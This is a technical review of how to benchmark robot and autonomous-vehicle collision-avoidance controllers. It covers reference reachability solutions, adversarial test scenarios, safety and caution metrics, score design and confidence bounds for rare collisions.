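If a start state is verified as safe, a better policy could have avoided any collision that follows. If a controller has a hard guarantee, even one collision from such a start means that the proof or the code has a mistake, or that the system does not behave as the model assumes. All controllers need the same starts, preferably taken from the reference solution's safe set. If each ran only from states that its own method had verified, the most cautious method would be tested from the easiest starts. On problems too large for a reference solution, the designer can construct clearly safe starts, as Feng and Sahin did. Starts that pass only the statistical check are less reliable, because a few may be unsafe.

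Start states near the boundary of the safe set test whether a controller reacts correctly when it has little room for error. When obstacles move at random, this boundary may not be sharp, but the robot's choice still matters more from some starts than from others. In the earlier hand-worked example, a robot 3 metres from the obstacle could hesitate for one step and still be certain to escape, while a robot at 0.25 metres was certain to be hit. At 1.15 metres, the robot was more than seven times as likely to survive if it sidestepped at once as if it hesitated. A benchmark with many starts like this can distinguish between controllers in relatively few runs, but its collision rates will be much higher than in ordinary use.

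A benchmark can estimate how often a controller will collide in practice only if its start states are drawn from the conditions expected in use. This requires data, such as recorded positions and speeds of pedestrians where the robot will work. Most runs from such starts are uneventful. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time, or under 11 seconds in ten hours. A good and a mediocre controller may therefore get nearly identical scores unless the number of runs is very large.

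### Matching the length of a run to the guarantee

A run should not last longer than the guarantee it is meant to test, or the benchmark will count collisions that the guarantee does not cover. Givens and colleagues, for example, used a one-second horizon on all their test systems, including the two-aircraft game Air3D, so a three-second run would be too long for any of them.

A test longer than the guarantee's horizon requires a longer horizon or a proof that the robot can stay safe indefinitely. Restarting the calculation at every step is not automatically enough, because a state that is safe for the next second can lead to an unsafe one. Runs that are too short end before some mistakes have led to a collision, as the six-step test by Garg and colleagues showed. It is simplest to choose the length of the task first, compute the reference solution and the guarantee for that length, and stop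 every run there.

### From fixed obstacles to pursuers

Obstacles that move along fixed paths are the easiest kind. They test whether a controller can time its movements, but one that can predict the paths may do well even if it cannot handle surprises. The search algorithm A*, for example, never failed among sprinklers that turned at known, constant rates.

Random movement removes that advantage. If the designer includes the movement probabilities in the model, stochastic reachability can also compute the lowest achievable collision probability. However, randomly moving obstacles rarely expose a controller's particular weaknesses. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) points out that random testing often produces only trivial disturbances.

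When an obstacle pursues the robot, the appropriate reference is the worst-case calculation, in which the obstacle plays perfectly. A weaker pursuer can make a controller look much safer than it is. Feng and Sahin tested this in a game with two pursuers and one evader on a field with an obstacle in the middle, comparing their learned policies with a planner that simulates many possible control sequences before each move. The planner's pursuers never caught the learned evader, but the learned pursuers caught it in 42% of runs.

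### Obstacles trained to cause collisions

A designer can also train the obstacle by deep RL and reward it for hitting the robot. Behzadan and Munir (2018) proposed this as a benchmark in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*. They argued that random or hand-written obstacles were likely to miss dangerous states specific to the controller being tested. In their framework, the adversary could try to hit the tested car, make it hit something else or force it off its intended path.

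Behzadan and Munir tested the direct attack in TORCS, a racing simulator, on one car that used deep RL and another that used model predictive control. They trained a separate adversary for each target, which received 200 points for a collision and lost points in proportion to its distance from the target. Training took 470 episodes against the predictive controller and 890 against the deep RL car. Averaged over 100 test runs, the time to collision was 22.44 seconds for the predictive controller and 51.31 seconds for the deep RL car. They concluded that the deep RL car was more resilient to direct collisions.

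The times alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. The adversary that needed more training may have been the worse attacker, and the experiment had no reference solution to show how quickly a perfect attacker would have succeeded. The adversary's total reward was also higher against the deep RL car, at 15,400 compared with 13,900. If these totals are plain sums, each represents at least 70 time steps in contact, so the runs must have continued after the first hit. The deep RL car may have been hit later but for longer. Behzadan and Munir call the deep RL car "more resilient but less robust". Neither car had a formal guarantee, so the experiment compared two particular controllers rather than deep RL with formal methods.

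An adversary can show that a failure exists, often quickly. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used an adversary to choose start conditions instead of obstacle movements. They trained a network on failures from earlier, weaker versions of an agent, then used it to pick the most dangerous-looking start from each random batch. For a simulated racing car, random testing needed a median of 1,000 episodes to find a crash, while the adversary needed 5. For a humanoid that had to stay standing, the figures were 110,000 and 33.

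An adversary's success rate measures how well it finds failures, not how often they will happen in use. In *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), language models wrote scenarios with two hostile cars, and about 91% ended in a collision. To get a real-world collision rate, a tester would also have to know how often drivers behave like those two cars, which is why Uesato and colleagues treat finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks. An unsuccessful search also does not prove that a controller is safe, because a stronger adversary might still find a failure.

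### Making the attack avoidable

A collision is weak evidence about a controller if nothing could have prevented it. Adversaries tend to produce such collisions because trapping the robot is an effective way to hit it. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that an established search method often found unavoidable failures and kept finding the same types.

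*FREA* (2024) proposed limiting an adversary's aggression to what the tested vehicle can escape. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a limit in *SaFeR*. They trained a network to estimate whether the tested car could still avoid a collision, and penalised any attacking move that would make escape impossible. They then ran each attack twice, once against a recorded car that did not react and once against a planner that did.

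| Attack method | Collisions with the recorded car | Scenarios that the reacting planner solved |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR without the limit | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR with the limit | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| ADV-BMT, a rival method | 91.5% | 32.4% |

The method with the most collisions had the fewest solvable scenarios. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of the collisions ADV-BMT produces are unavoidable, but their test doesn't establish that, because a better planner might have avoided more of them. The last column therefore gives only a minimum for the share of scenarios that had a solution.

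Finding an actual escape route is better evidence that an attack is avoidable. Seyam and colleagues searched for a path that would keep the tested car at least 4 metres from the attacker after a one-second reaction delay, and rejected the 15% of attacks for which they found none. The delay is important because escaping before the attack is visible would require knowing about it in advance. For the same reason, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, let the tested car respond to the attacker only once the attack has begun.

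Ghazal and colleagues used a rougher rule, which counted a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of room to the side or enough distance ahead to stop. About 40% of collisions met this rule when the tested car drove at the speed limit, and about 80% when its target speed was 20% lower. Driving too fast can therefore make a collision look unavoidable, because the rule covers only the last two seconds. A reference solution computed from the start of the run does not have this problem.

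If a benchmark includes a controller with a formal guarantee, adversarial obstacles must stay within the limits that the guarantee assumes. If it assumes that obstacles never exceed 4.5 metres per second, a collision with one moving at 6 would not disprove it. Faster obstacles are still useful for testing how each controller copes with model mismatch, but they belong in a separate test.

### Adversaries tuned against one controller

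An adversary trained against one controller learns that controller's weaknesses, so using it to compare several controllers would be unfair. Seyam and colleagues ran the same search for attacks against two driving systems. The attacks found against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins and almost never head-on, while those found against SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking in front of the car. They then retrained each system on each set of attacks separately. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on the attacks found against it, but by only 6.7 after training on those found against SparseDrive.

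Other researchers have found more overlap. In *Challenger* (2025), a substantial share of the scenarios selected because one driving model failed also caused failures in others. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a trained adversary remained effective against a different planner without being retrained. But even if many attacks transfer, the comparison remains biased. If a designer keeps only scenarios in which controller A fails, A's failure rate is 100%, and no other controller can do worse.

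A fairer design trains an adversary against each controller, using the same amount of computation for each, and runs every controller against every adversary. The adversaries should react to the controller being tested, because if they replay recorded paths, a controller that merely drives at a different speed may never encounter the attack. Repeating the training of each adversary several times would also reduce the risk that a controller looks safe because its adversary was poorly trained.

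The rule against targeting a single controller has one useful exception, which is searching for situations where one controller fails and another does not. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a version of its method that does this, and demonstrates the basic method on an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each such situation also shows that the collision was avoidable, provided that both controllers faced the same start state and obstacle behaviour. Searching equally hard in both directions would find situations that each controller can handle and the other cannot, but the number found would not show which controller is safer overall.

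### Pairing small problems with large ones

Exact answers exist mainly for small problems, while the case for deep RL rests on large ones, so a benchmark needs both. Givens and colleagues first used Air3D and its six-variable version, whose solutions are known, and then two larger problems for which they had no exact solution, one with three cooperating vehicles (nine variables) and one with a quadrotor (thirteen).

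Success on a small problem may not carry over to a large one, but the number of variables is a poor measure of difficulty. On the 40-variable system with a known solution, Feng and Sahin's method and DeepReachMPC were almost equally accurate, with mean squared errors of 0.006 and 0.007. In the narrow passage, which has only ten variables but no known solution, one policy succeeded in 99.71% of realistic runs and the other in 2.50%. The narrow passage requires planning over eight seconds, while the 40-variable problem lasts only one second.

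Knowledge about the testing tools carries over best to larger problems. On Air3D, a designer can compare a trained adversary with the perfect opponent from the reference solution. If the perfect opponent can force a collision from a given start and the trained one repeatedly fails to cause one, the trained adversary is too weak to be trusted on a larger problem. If it succeeds, that is encouraging but doesn't prove it will also be strong against a robot in a crowd. The designer can also check the statistical verification by comparing the set it passes with the true safe set.

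The exact solution for one obstacle can sometimes also apply to a crowd. Suppose a robot moves at up to 1 metre per second among obstacles that move at up to 4.5 metres per second. In a 1.2-second run, the robot and an obstacle can close a gap of at most 6.6 metres. If only one obstacle starts within that distance, no other can touch the robot, and the one-obstacle solution gives the lowest achievable collision probability for the whole crowd. The learned policy still observes the crowded surroundings it was trained for. A benchmark could use such starts to measure exactly how much each controller's collision probability exceeds this minimum, then add a second and a third nearby obstacle to see how quickly each controller gets worse.

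Grid solutions need checking even for small problems. Feng and Sahin ran a conventional grid solver on a four-variable game in which a robot had to avoid a hostile pedestrian. In 1,569 of 20,000 runs, the solver's own policy collided from a start that the solver had classified as safe. The same happened in 206 runs with their neural method. The grid solution had visible numerical errors, which Feng and Sahin attribute to the different strengths of the two players, since the robot could change speed but the pedestrian could turn faster. A benchmark designer who treated the grid solution as exact would have blamed the tested controllers for some of those collisions.

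## Metrics for safety, caution and task performance

A benchmark has to measure task performance as well as safety, because a robot that never leaves its starting point can get an excellent safety score. If pedestrians walk round it, it has no collisions, keeps its distance and never triggers its safety filter, but it doesn't reach its goal. The benchmark also has to measure caution, because a filter can prevent collisions simply by treating most situations as dangerous.

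### Collisions and completed tasks

The *collision rate* is the share of runs with at least one collision, and it depends on what the simulator counts as a collision. HA-VLN, a simulator for robots that navigate among people, registers a collision only when the robot tries to move and something blocks it. *EvoPlan* (2026) points out that HA-VLN therefore never counts a person walking into a stationary robot. A robot that never moved would have a collision rate of zero in this simulator.

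*EvoPlan* also separates collisions the robot could have prevented by stopping at the last moment from those in which a person crossed its path from the side or from behind. For one policy, a safety filter cut the preventable collisions from 11.4% of runs to 0.8%, and the crossing collisions from 18.7% to 4.4%. This split is more informative than the total but, like the two-second rule of Ghazal and colleagues, it doesn't account for what the robot could have done earlier.

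*Excess collision probability* takes all of those options into account. If $p_\pi(x)$ is the collision probability of policy $\pi$ from start state $x$, $p^*(x)$ the lowest achievable and $D$ the start distribution, the average excess is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\,p_\pi(x)-p^*(x)\,\right].$$

This metric compares a policy with the best one possible, unlike aviation's risk ratio, which compares a safety system with having none. It needs a reference solution and, like any average over starts, can hide a few from which the policy always collides. A policy with no excess may still be too dangerous to use, like the optimal policy in the hand-worked example, so the collision rate should appear next to the excess.

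*Task success* is the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal within the time limit. It can distinguish between controllers that have the same collision rate. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained a simulated car to swerve round a stationary obstacle on a slippery road and return to its lane. All three versions of their controller avoided the obstacle every time, but they reached the target in 100%, 90% and 70% of runs. A successful run also required the car to stay on the road and not turn too far, so a car that avoided the obstacle but left the road would count as collision-free but not as successful. With only ten random seeds, the order of the three versions is uncertain.

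Separate success and collision rates don't show whether the successes and the collisions happened in the same runs. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a study of robot-arm policies, therefore adds *safe success*, the share of runs that complete the task without a collision. With a stationary hazard, one system completed the task in 53.5% of runs but did so safely in only 14.7%. Of two better systems, one completed more tasks (63.0% against 60.3%), but the other had slightly more safe successes (52.4% against 51.6%).

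Unsafe successes are runs in which a robot completes its task but breaks a safety rule. Counting them can mislead readers about safety, because a robot that always fails has none. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine robot policies on simulated kitchen tasks, with rules against such things as pressing too hard on furniture or knocking over other objects. The policy $\pi_0$ had the fewest unsafe successes, 12.3% of all runs, but it completed only 32.4% of its tasks and broke at least one rule in 55.9% of runs, the second-highest rate of the nine.

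Completion time has a similar problem if it covers only successful runs. Suppose controller A finishes the easy half of the runs in 20 seconds each and fails the rest. Controller B finishes every run, taking 20 seconds on each easy one and 40 on each hard one. A's average time is 20 seconds and B's is 30, although B is never slower. Comparing times only on runs that both controllers completed, or counting every failure as the full time limit, avoids this.

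### Near misses

Collisions may be too rare to distinguish between two good controllers, so researchers also measure how close the robot came to colliding. *Minimum separation* is the shortest distance between the robot and any obstacle during a run, and researchers usually average it over runs.

The average minimum separation can be higher for a controller that collides more often. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) used simulated cars that had to merge to test a filter that predicts changes in traffic conditions. Without the filter, the collision rate was 17.5% and the minimum separation averaged 19.4. With it, the collision rate fell to 0.2% and the average separation fell to 13.8. A simpler filter with a fixed constraint had the largest average separation, 27.5, but a collision rate of 6.7%. Each collision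 adds only one zero to the average, which a few runs on a nearly empty road can outweigh. A car may also have to pass close to others to merge at all. The share of runs in which separation drops below a set limit is harder to distort, because runs on empty roads can't cancel out close passes.

*Time to collision* adds speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to Hayward's work of 1972. For one vehicle following another, *hia-gat* (2026) gives it as

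$$\text{TTC}=\frac{d}{\Delta v},$$

where $d$ is the gap and $\Delta v$ the speed at which it closes. The formula applies only while the gap is closing. Two cars travelling at the same speed one metre apart therefore have no time to collision, although the second will hit the first if the first brakes hard.

The same time to collision can also describe very different situations. The robot from the braking example has a maximum deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. At 1 metre per second and 1 metre from a wall, it has a time to collision of one second and can stop in half a metre. At 4 metres per second and 4 metres from the wall, the time to collision is again one second, but the robot needs 8 metres to stop. Another metric, time to brake, measures how long the robot has before it must start braking. This is half a second in the first case, while in the second the robot should have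 started braking a second ago.

Time to collision also assumes that everyone keeps a constant speed and direction. *HERMES* (2026) notes that this is often false at urban intersections, where cars turn and yield and pedestrians change their paths. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that such measures depend mainly on their assumptions rather than on how often collisions follow. These measures are useful for finding runs to inspect, but a longer time to collision is weak evidence of fewer collisions.

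If a reference solution exists, its worst-case value is a better near-miss measure because it gives the margin the robot could still keep against a perfect opponent. A learned value needs more care. Jiang and colleagues report that the version of their controller with the lowest success rate came closest to the edge of a learned safe set, but they had trained the other two versions to stay inside that set, so the measure favoured those two.

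### How hard the robot hits

A collision rate counts a brush against a sleeve the same as a fatal crash. Fan and colleagues make the same point about contact forces. With a limit of 200 newtons, a yes-or-no metric counts 201 and 500 newtons as the same violation. Their severity index rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at twice the limit, so 201 newtons scores 0.005 and 500 newtons scores 1. By this index, $\pi_0$ had the most severe violations of the nine policies, despite having the fewest unsafe successes. But the index is capped at 1, so 400 and 4,000 newtons score the same.

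For cars and pedestrians, real injuries can supply the weights. Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). For a vehicle of average front height and a pedestrian of average age, Monfort and Mueller's formula for the risk of serious or fatal injury at impact speed $v$, in kilometres per hour, is roughly

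$$r(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,0.460-0.091\,(v-42.8)}}.$$

The risk is about 10% at 24 kilometres per hour (15 miles per hour) and rises steeply with speed. According to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), it is 18% at 20 miles per hour, with a 1% risk of death, and 67% at 35 miles per hour, with a 19% risk of death.

Suppose one controller hits a pedestrian in 2% of runs, always at 20 miles per hour, and another in 1% of runs, always at 35. In 10,000 runs, the slower controller would cause 200 collisions, 36 serious or fatal injuries and 2 deaths. The faster one would cause 100 collisions, 67 serious or fatal injuries and 19 deaths. The collision rate favors the faster controller, which almost anyone would consider more dangerous. A *severity-weighted loss* corrects this by scoring each collision as $r(v)$ and each run without a collision as zero, then averaging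 over all runs.

The reference solution has to use the same weights. At a collision state, the loss $L_n(x)$ is $r(v)$ at the impact speed. Everywhere else, the recursion becomes

$$L_n(x)=\min_u\sum_w p(w)\,L_{n+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big),$$

with a loss of zero for a robot that reaches the last step safely. The best policy may now be a different one. For example, a car might have a choice between braking, which leads to a certain collision at 15 miles per hour, and swerving, which has an even chance of escape or of a collision at 35. Swerving halves the collision probability but more than triples the risk of serious injury, from 10% to about 34%.

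These weights apply to people aged 16 or over struck by the front of a passenger vehicle in the United States. Even within this group, the risk depends heavily on the vehicle. At 35 miles per hour, IIHS estimates a 52% risk of serious injury for a car of median height and 91% for a median pickup truck. Delivery robots and ships need separate risk curves.

### ConDR and the choice of metric

Filters and reachability methods also predict which states are unsafe, and these predictions can be compared with the true unsafe set. The *missed-danger rate* is the share of truly unsafe states that a method classifies as safe, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of truly safe states that it classifies as unsafe. *Overlap*, also called intersection over union, reflects both kinds of error. It is the size of the region in both the predicted and the true unsafe set, divided by the size of the region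 in at least one of them. The *intervention rate* is the share of time steps in which a filter changes the policy's action.

Givens and colleagues measured all of these and also counted collisions, so their paper is a good test of the metrics themselves. Their method, ConDR, is a version of DeepReach designed to err on the side of caution. The network can only subtract from the present safety margin $g$, so its value never exceeds $g$. Training penalises errors in the dangerous direction more heavily and aims for a small margin, $\epsilon$, beyond what the equation requires. A further penalty discourages the network from classifying every state as unsafe.

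ConDR was compared with DeepReach and with MADR, which also learns from simulated trajectories in which the disturbance acts as an opponent. A fourth method, ConDR-MADR, combines ConDR and MADR. In the collision test on Air3D, the two-aircraft game, the evader flew straight ahead unless the filter took over, and the pursuer always turned towards it as fast as possible. Every starting state was safe according to the grid solution.

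| Method | Overlap | Missed dangers | False alarms | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | – | 17.8% |
| DeepReach | 0.939 | 0.22% | 0.59% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| ConDR | 0.929 | 0.09% | 0.71% | 5.5% | 0% |
| MADR | 0.952 | 2.66% | 0.21% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| ConDR-MADR | 0.963 | 1.72% | 0.20% | 5.8% | 7.7% |

ConDR had the lowest overlap and no collisions, while ConDR-MADR had the highest overlap and collided in 7.7% of runs. The reason is that overlap treats the two kinds of error almost equally. If $U$ is the number of unsafe states, $m$ the number of missed dangers and $f$ the number of false alarms, then

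$$\text{overlap}=\frac{U-m}{U+f}.$$

The true unsafe set fills 8.63% of the state space, or about 863 of every 10,000 states. ConDR misses about one of these and raises 65 false alarms, so its overlap with the true set is 862/928, or 0.929. ConDR-MADR misses 15 and raises 18 false alarms, which gives 848/881, or about 0.963. ConDR-MADR makes half as many errors overall, but far more of them are missed unsafe states, which can lead to collisions.

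Ranking by missed dangers alone can also mislead. In one experiment by Givens and colleagues, the network labeled everything unsafe after they removed the penalty that prevents this. It missed no dangers, but the evader collided in 34.8% of runs, nearly twice as often as with no filter, because the filter was always in control and steered by the slope of a value function that had learned nothing useful.

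A version of ConDR with the margin $\epsilon$ and one of the training terms removed missed only 0.02% of dangers, fewer than the full method, but collided in 2.2% of runs. The missed-danger rate counts every unsafe state equally, whereas an aircraft under attack spends its time near the boundary of the unsafe set, where a few errors can cause most of the collisions. A filter can also detect a danger correctly and still steer the aircraft the wrong way.

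The intervention rates were nearly identical, so they could not have predicted the collisions. An intervention rate is also hard to interpret alone, because it is zero both for a filter that never detects danger and for a perfect filter behind a policy that never selects a dangerous action.

On Air6D, the same game in six variables, ConDR again had the fewest collisions of the learned methods. It collided in 2.1% of runs against the pursuer and in 7.8% against a stronger opponent that chose its turns with a trained network. Without a filter, the rates were 14.0% and 16.0%. Every start was safe, so all of ConDR's collisions count as excess. A ranking of the learned methods would put ConDR first without showing this excess. The true excess may be higher, because neither opponent played perfectly.

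On the two larger systems, ConDR reduced collisions from 15.5% to 4.2% with three cooperating vehicles and from 8.5% to 5.2% with a quadrotor. Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, because the researchers chose the starting states only for their distance from the obstacles. The size of ConDR's shortfall on these systems is therefore unknown.

### Comparing methods at matched safety

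A cautious method might be no better than an ordinary one with a larger safety margin. Adjusting all the methods until they are equally safe and then comparing how much task performance each one loses would test this. Each of these networks outputs a value $V(x)$, and the usual rule classifies a state as unsafe if $V(x)\le 0$. Replacing the zero with a threshold $c$ makes the method more cautious when $c$ is positive and less cautious when it is negative.

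Givens and colleagues set each method's threshold to the lowest value that met a target for missed dangers, then measured the volume of the predicted unsafe set. At a target of 1%, ConDR's unsafe set filled 8.82% of the Air3D state space and DeepReach's filled 9.00%, so ConDR placed the boundary more accurately rather than just labelling more states unsafe. ConDR had no such advantage on Air6D, where its unsafe set filled 7.63% and DeepReach's filled 7.60%, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs.

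Even the strictest target, a 1% missed-danger rate, was more than ten times ConDR's own rate on either system. Matching it exactly required making ConDR less cautious than its designers intended, so these volumes are weak evidence about the setting people would use in practice.

Comparing the methods at equal collision rates is more convincing. On Air3D, the researchers raised each method's threshold while the evader flew from verified-safe starts. DeepReach and MADR also reached zero collisions, but only at thresholds of 0.03 or more, where they intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR did at a threshold of zero. The original intervention rates did not show how much more DeepReach and MADR had to intervene to avoid collisions, because the methods were not equally safe.

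Matching methods by missed dangers requires knowing the true unsafe set. On larger problems, a tester can instead match them by collisions or compare verified volume at the same permitted failure rate. In either case, the tester should choose the thresholds on one set of starting states and compare the methods on another.

### Testing beyond the model

All the results above come from a simulator that matches the filter's model. To test model mismatch, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same fraction, $M$, but left the filter's model unchanged. They trained versions of ConDR with built-in margins $\epsilon$ of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. For each version, collisions stayed roughly flat until $M$ reached about the size of $\epsilon$, then rose. With no margin, ConDR deteriorated almost as quickly as DeepReach. Overlap fell roughly linearly as the margin increased.

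A theorem in the paper explains the pattern. If the value function satisfies the reachability equation with $\epsilon$ to spare everywhere, it remains conservative as long as the mismatch changes the equation's dynamics term by no more than $\epsilon$. This term is the rate at which the safety margin changes, while $M$ is a fraction of the aircraft's speed, so the near equality of $\epsilon$ and $M$ is specific to this game. At 0.75 metres per second, the speed Bansal and Tomlin used, a 10% mismatch can change the relative velocity by 0.15 metres per second. If the value changes by one unit per metre, as plain distance does, a margin of 0.10 would cover a mismatch of only about 7% in the worst case. A trained network doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition everywhere, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the flat part of the curve, which is a test result.

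A sweep like this is worth running for every controller in a benchmark, including the learned policy on its own. The tester should recompute the reference solution at each level of mismatch, because a faster pursuer can force collisions from more starting states, so some of the rise in collisions would occur with any controller.

### Why a single score is not enough

With so many metrics, it is tempting to combine them into one score. CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard, did this by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrank with every infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that the best strategy was often to stop early. If a car completes a fraction $x$ of a route of $L$ kilometres, and its infractions multiply the score by $I$ for every kilometre driven, the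 expected score is about

$$100\,x\,I^{xL}.$$

Driving further raises $x$ but shrinks the other factor exponentially. The best stopping point is $x=-1/(L\ln I)$, unless this is above 1. For their own car, with $I=0.43$ on routes of about 10.3 kilometres, this point was 11.5% of the route. When they programmed the car to stop after about 1.5 kilometres, route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5% and the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although the car drove no better.

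CARLA's organisers confirmed that entrants had learned to stop early, and they changed the formula in March 2025. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is

$$\frac{100\,x}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ its weight, which is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle and 0.6 for a fixed object. If infractions occur at a steady rate, stopping early no longer pays.

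The new formula still weighs safety against progress in a way that few readers will notice. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that hits nobody and completes half of it. Hitting a second pedestrian lowers the first car's score by only 17 more points, and hitting a third by only 8. Impact speed doesn't affect the score. These choices may be defensible, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell which of the two cars earned it.

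A *trade-off curve* lets readers decide how much collision risk to accept for task success. The tester runs each controller at several levels of caution, for example with different thresholds $c$, and plots task success against collision probability or severity-weighted loss. A learned policy without such a setting needs several training runs with different collision penalties. A controller with higher success at every level of risk is better on both measures. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much risk is acceptable. Safe RL benchmarks that give every method the same cost budget compare them at only one point on the curve.

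In Tomashevskiy's results, adding the fixed constraint lowered the collision rate from 17.5% to 6.7% but also lowered the reward from 10.5 to 9.9, so the choice between those two controllers depends on how heavily collisions are weighted against reward. The full filter had a collision rate of 0.2% and a reward of 11.7, so it is better than both under any weighting.

If a controller has a formal guarantee, the plot should mark the settings at which the guarantee holds. For example, lowering the threshold of an exact reachability filter below zero may improve task success without causing collisions in the test, but the filter then permits states from which a collision is possible under the model.

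## How many trials rare collisions require

The earlier rule of thumb, that $n$ runs without a collision put a controller's collision probability below about $3/n$, follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the controller's true collision probability per run. If the runs are independent, it survives all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. A high value of $p$ would make a clean test very unlikely, so a clean test is evidence against it. The highest value that still gives a clean test a 5% chance satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$. With 95% confidence, then,

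$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded up slightly. "95% confidence" means that if the true collision rate were above the bound, a test with no collisions would happen less than one time in twenty.

After 20 runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is still 13.9%. Garg and colleagues ran 20 repeats per position, so even where their actor never collided, its true collision rate could be that high. Givens and colleagues tested ConDR on 400 starts for each training seed, and 400 runs without a collision would lower the bound to 0.75%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million runs without a collision.

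Published robot tests often use far fewer trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials a reported rate was based on. The median was close to 20 trials.

The runs also have to be independent. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an episode of 1,000 steps is one trial. Twenty such episodes contain 20,000 decisions, but each decision depends on earlier ones in the same episode, so $n$ is 20.

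### When collisions do occur

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to tests with collisions. After $k$ collisions in $n$ runs, the upper bound is the collision rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer collisions would have a 5% chance. The formula uses the same sum as Lin and Bansal's verification check, but the tester solves for the failure rate instead of fixing it in advance. Four collisions in 400 runs, an observed rate of 1%, give an upper bound of 2.3%. A two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, runs from 0.27% to 2.5%.

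The usual interval, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, is unreliable when collisions are rare. If a test has no collisions, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only zero. Resampling the results has the same flaw. *HandsOn* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, ran ten trials per task and computed intervals by redrawing ten outcomes from each task's observed rate 20,000 times. An observed rate of zero produces zero in every redraw, and *HandsOn* warns that 0 out of 10 does not imply a true probability of zero. For ten runs without a collision, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the collision rate is 26%.

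*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pass-or-fail test based on this interval for buyers who can't inspect a controller's code. A run fails if the robot misses its goal or if its safety cost, a running total of violations, exceeds a set limit. A robot therefore fails if it stands still or if it reaches the goal by driving through hazards. A policy passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%, with 90% confidence.

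The table shows results for a simulated car after 10,000 episodes per policy. TRPO is an algorithm similar to PPO. The "constrained" versions adjust a penalty during training to keep the average safety cost below a limit.

| Policy | Missed goal | Exceeded safety budget | Either | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| Constrained PPO | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
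| TRPO | 0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| Constrained TRPO | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |

Constrained TRPO failed in fewer than 5% of its runs but still didn't pass. If this had been the only test, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 4.9%. But GS and colleagues tested each policy at nine noise settings, and each extra test gives a policy another chance to pass by luck. They therefore divided the permitted 10% chance of error by nine, a standard precaution called the Bonferroni correction, which raised the bound above the limit.

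The noise settings added random errors to the robot's observations and actions. In a second task, where a simple point robot had to reach a goal, constrained TRPO failed in 2.9% of runs without noise, 3.0% with action noise at the 10% level, and 38.9% with sensor noise at the 5% level. A safety certificate based on the noise-free runs would not have been valid for a robot with sensors that noisy.

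The choice of budget matters just as much. The tests allowed a cost of 100 per run, whereas training aimed for an average of 25. When GS and colleagues lowered the test budget to 25, the same policy's upper bound under small adversarial disturbances rose from 3.3% to 47.5%, averaged over the nine settings. This is to be expected, because a policy whose average cost is near 25 will often exceed 25. In a collision benchmark, any contact should count as a failure.

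GS and colleagues calculate that certifying a 5% failure rate takes 45 episodes if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, 105 if there are two and 306 if there are ten. The tester has to choose the number of episodes in advance. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly 5% has a 10% chance of passing a fixed test of 45 episodes, but about an 18% chance if the tester may extend the test to 77 episodes after one failure and then to 105 after a second.

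### One trained policy or the whole algorithm

GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm and task, always with random seed 0, so their certificates cover only those networks. A constrained TRPO policy trained with another seed would need its own test.

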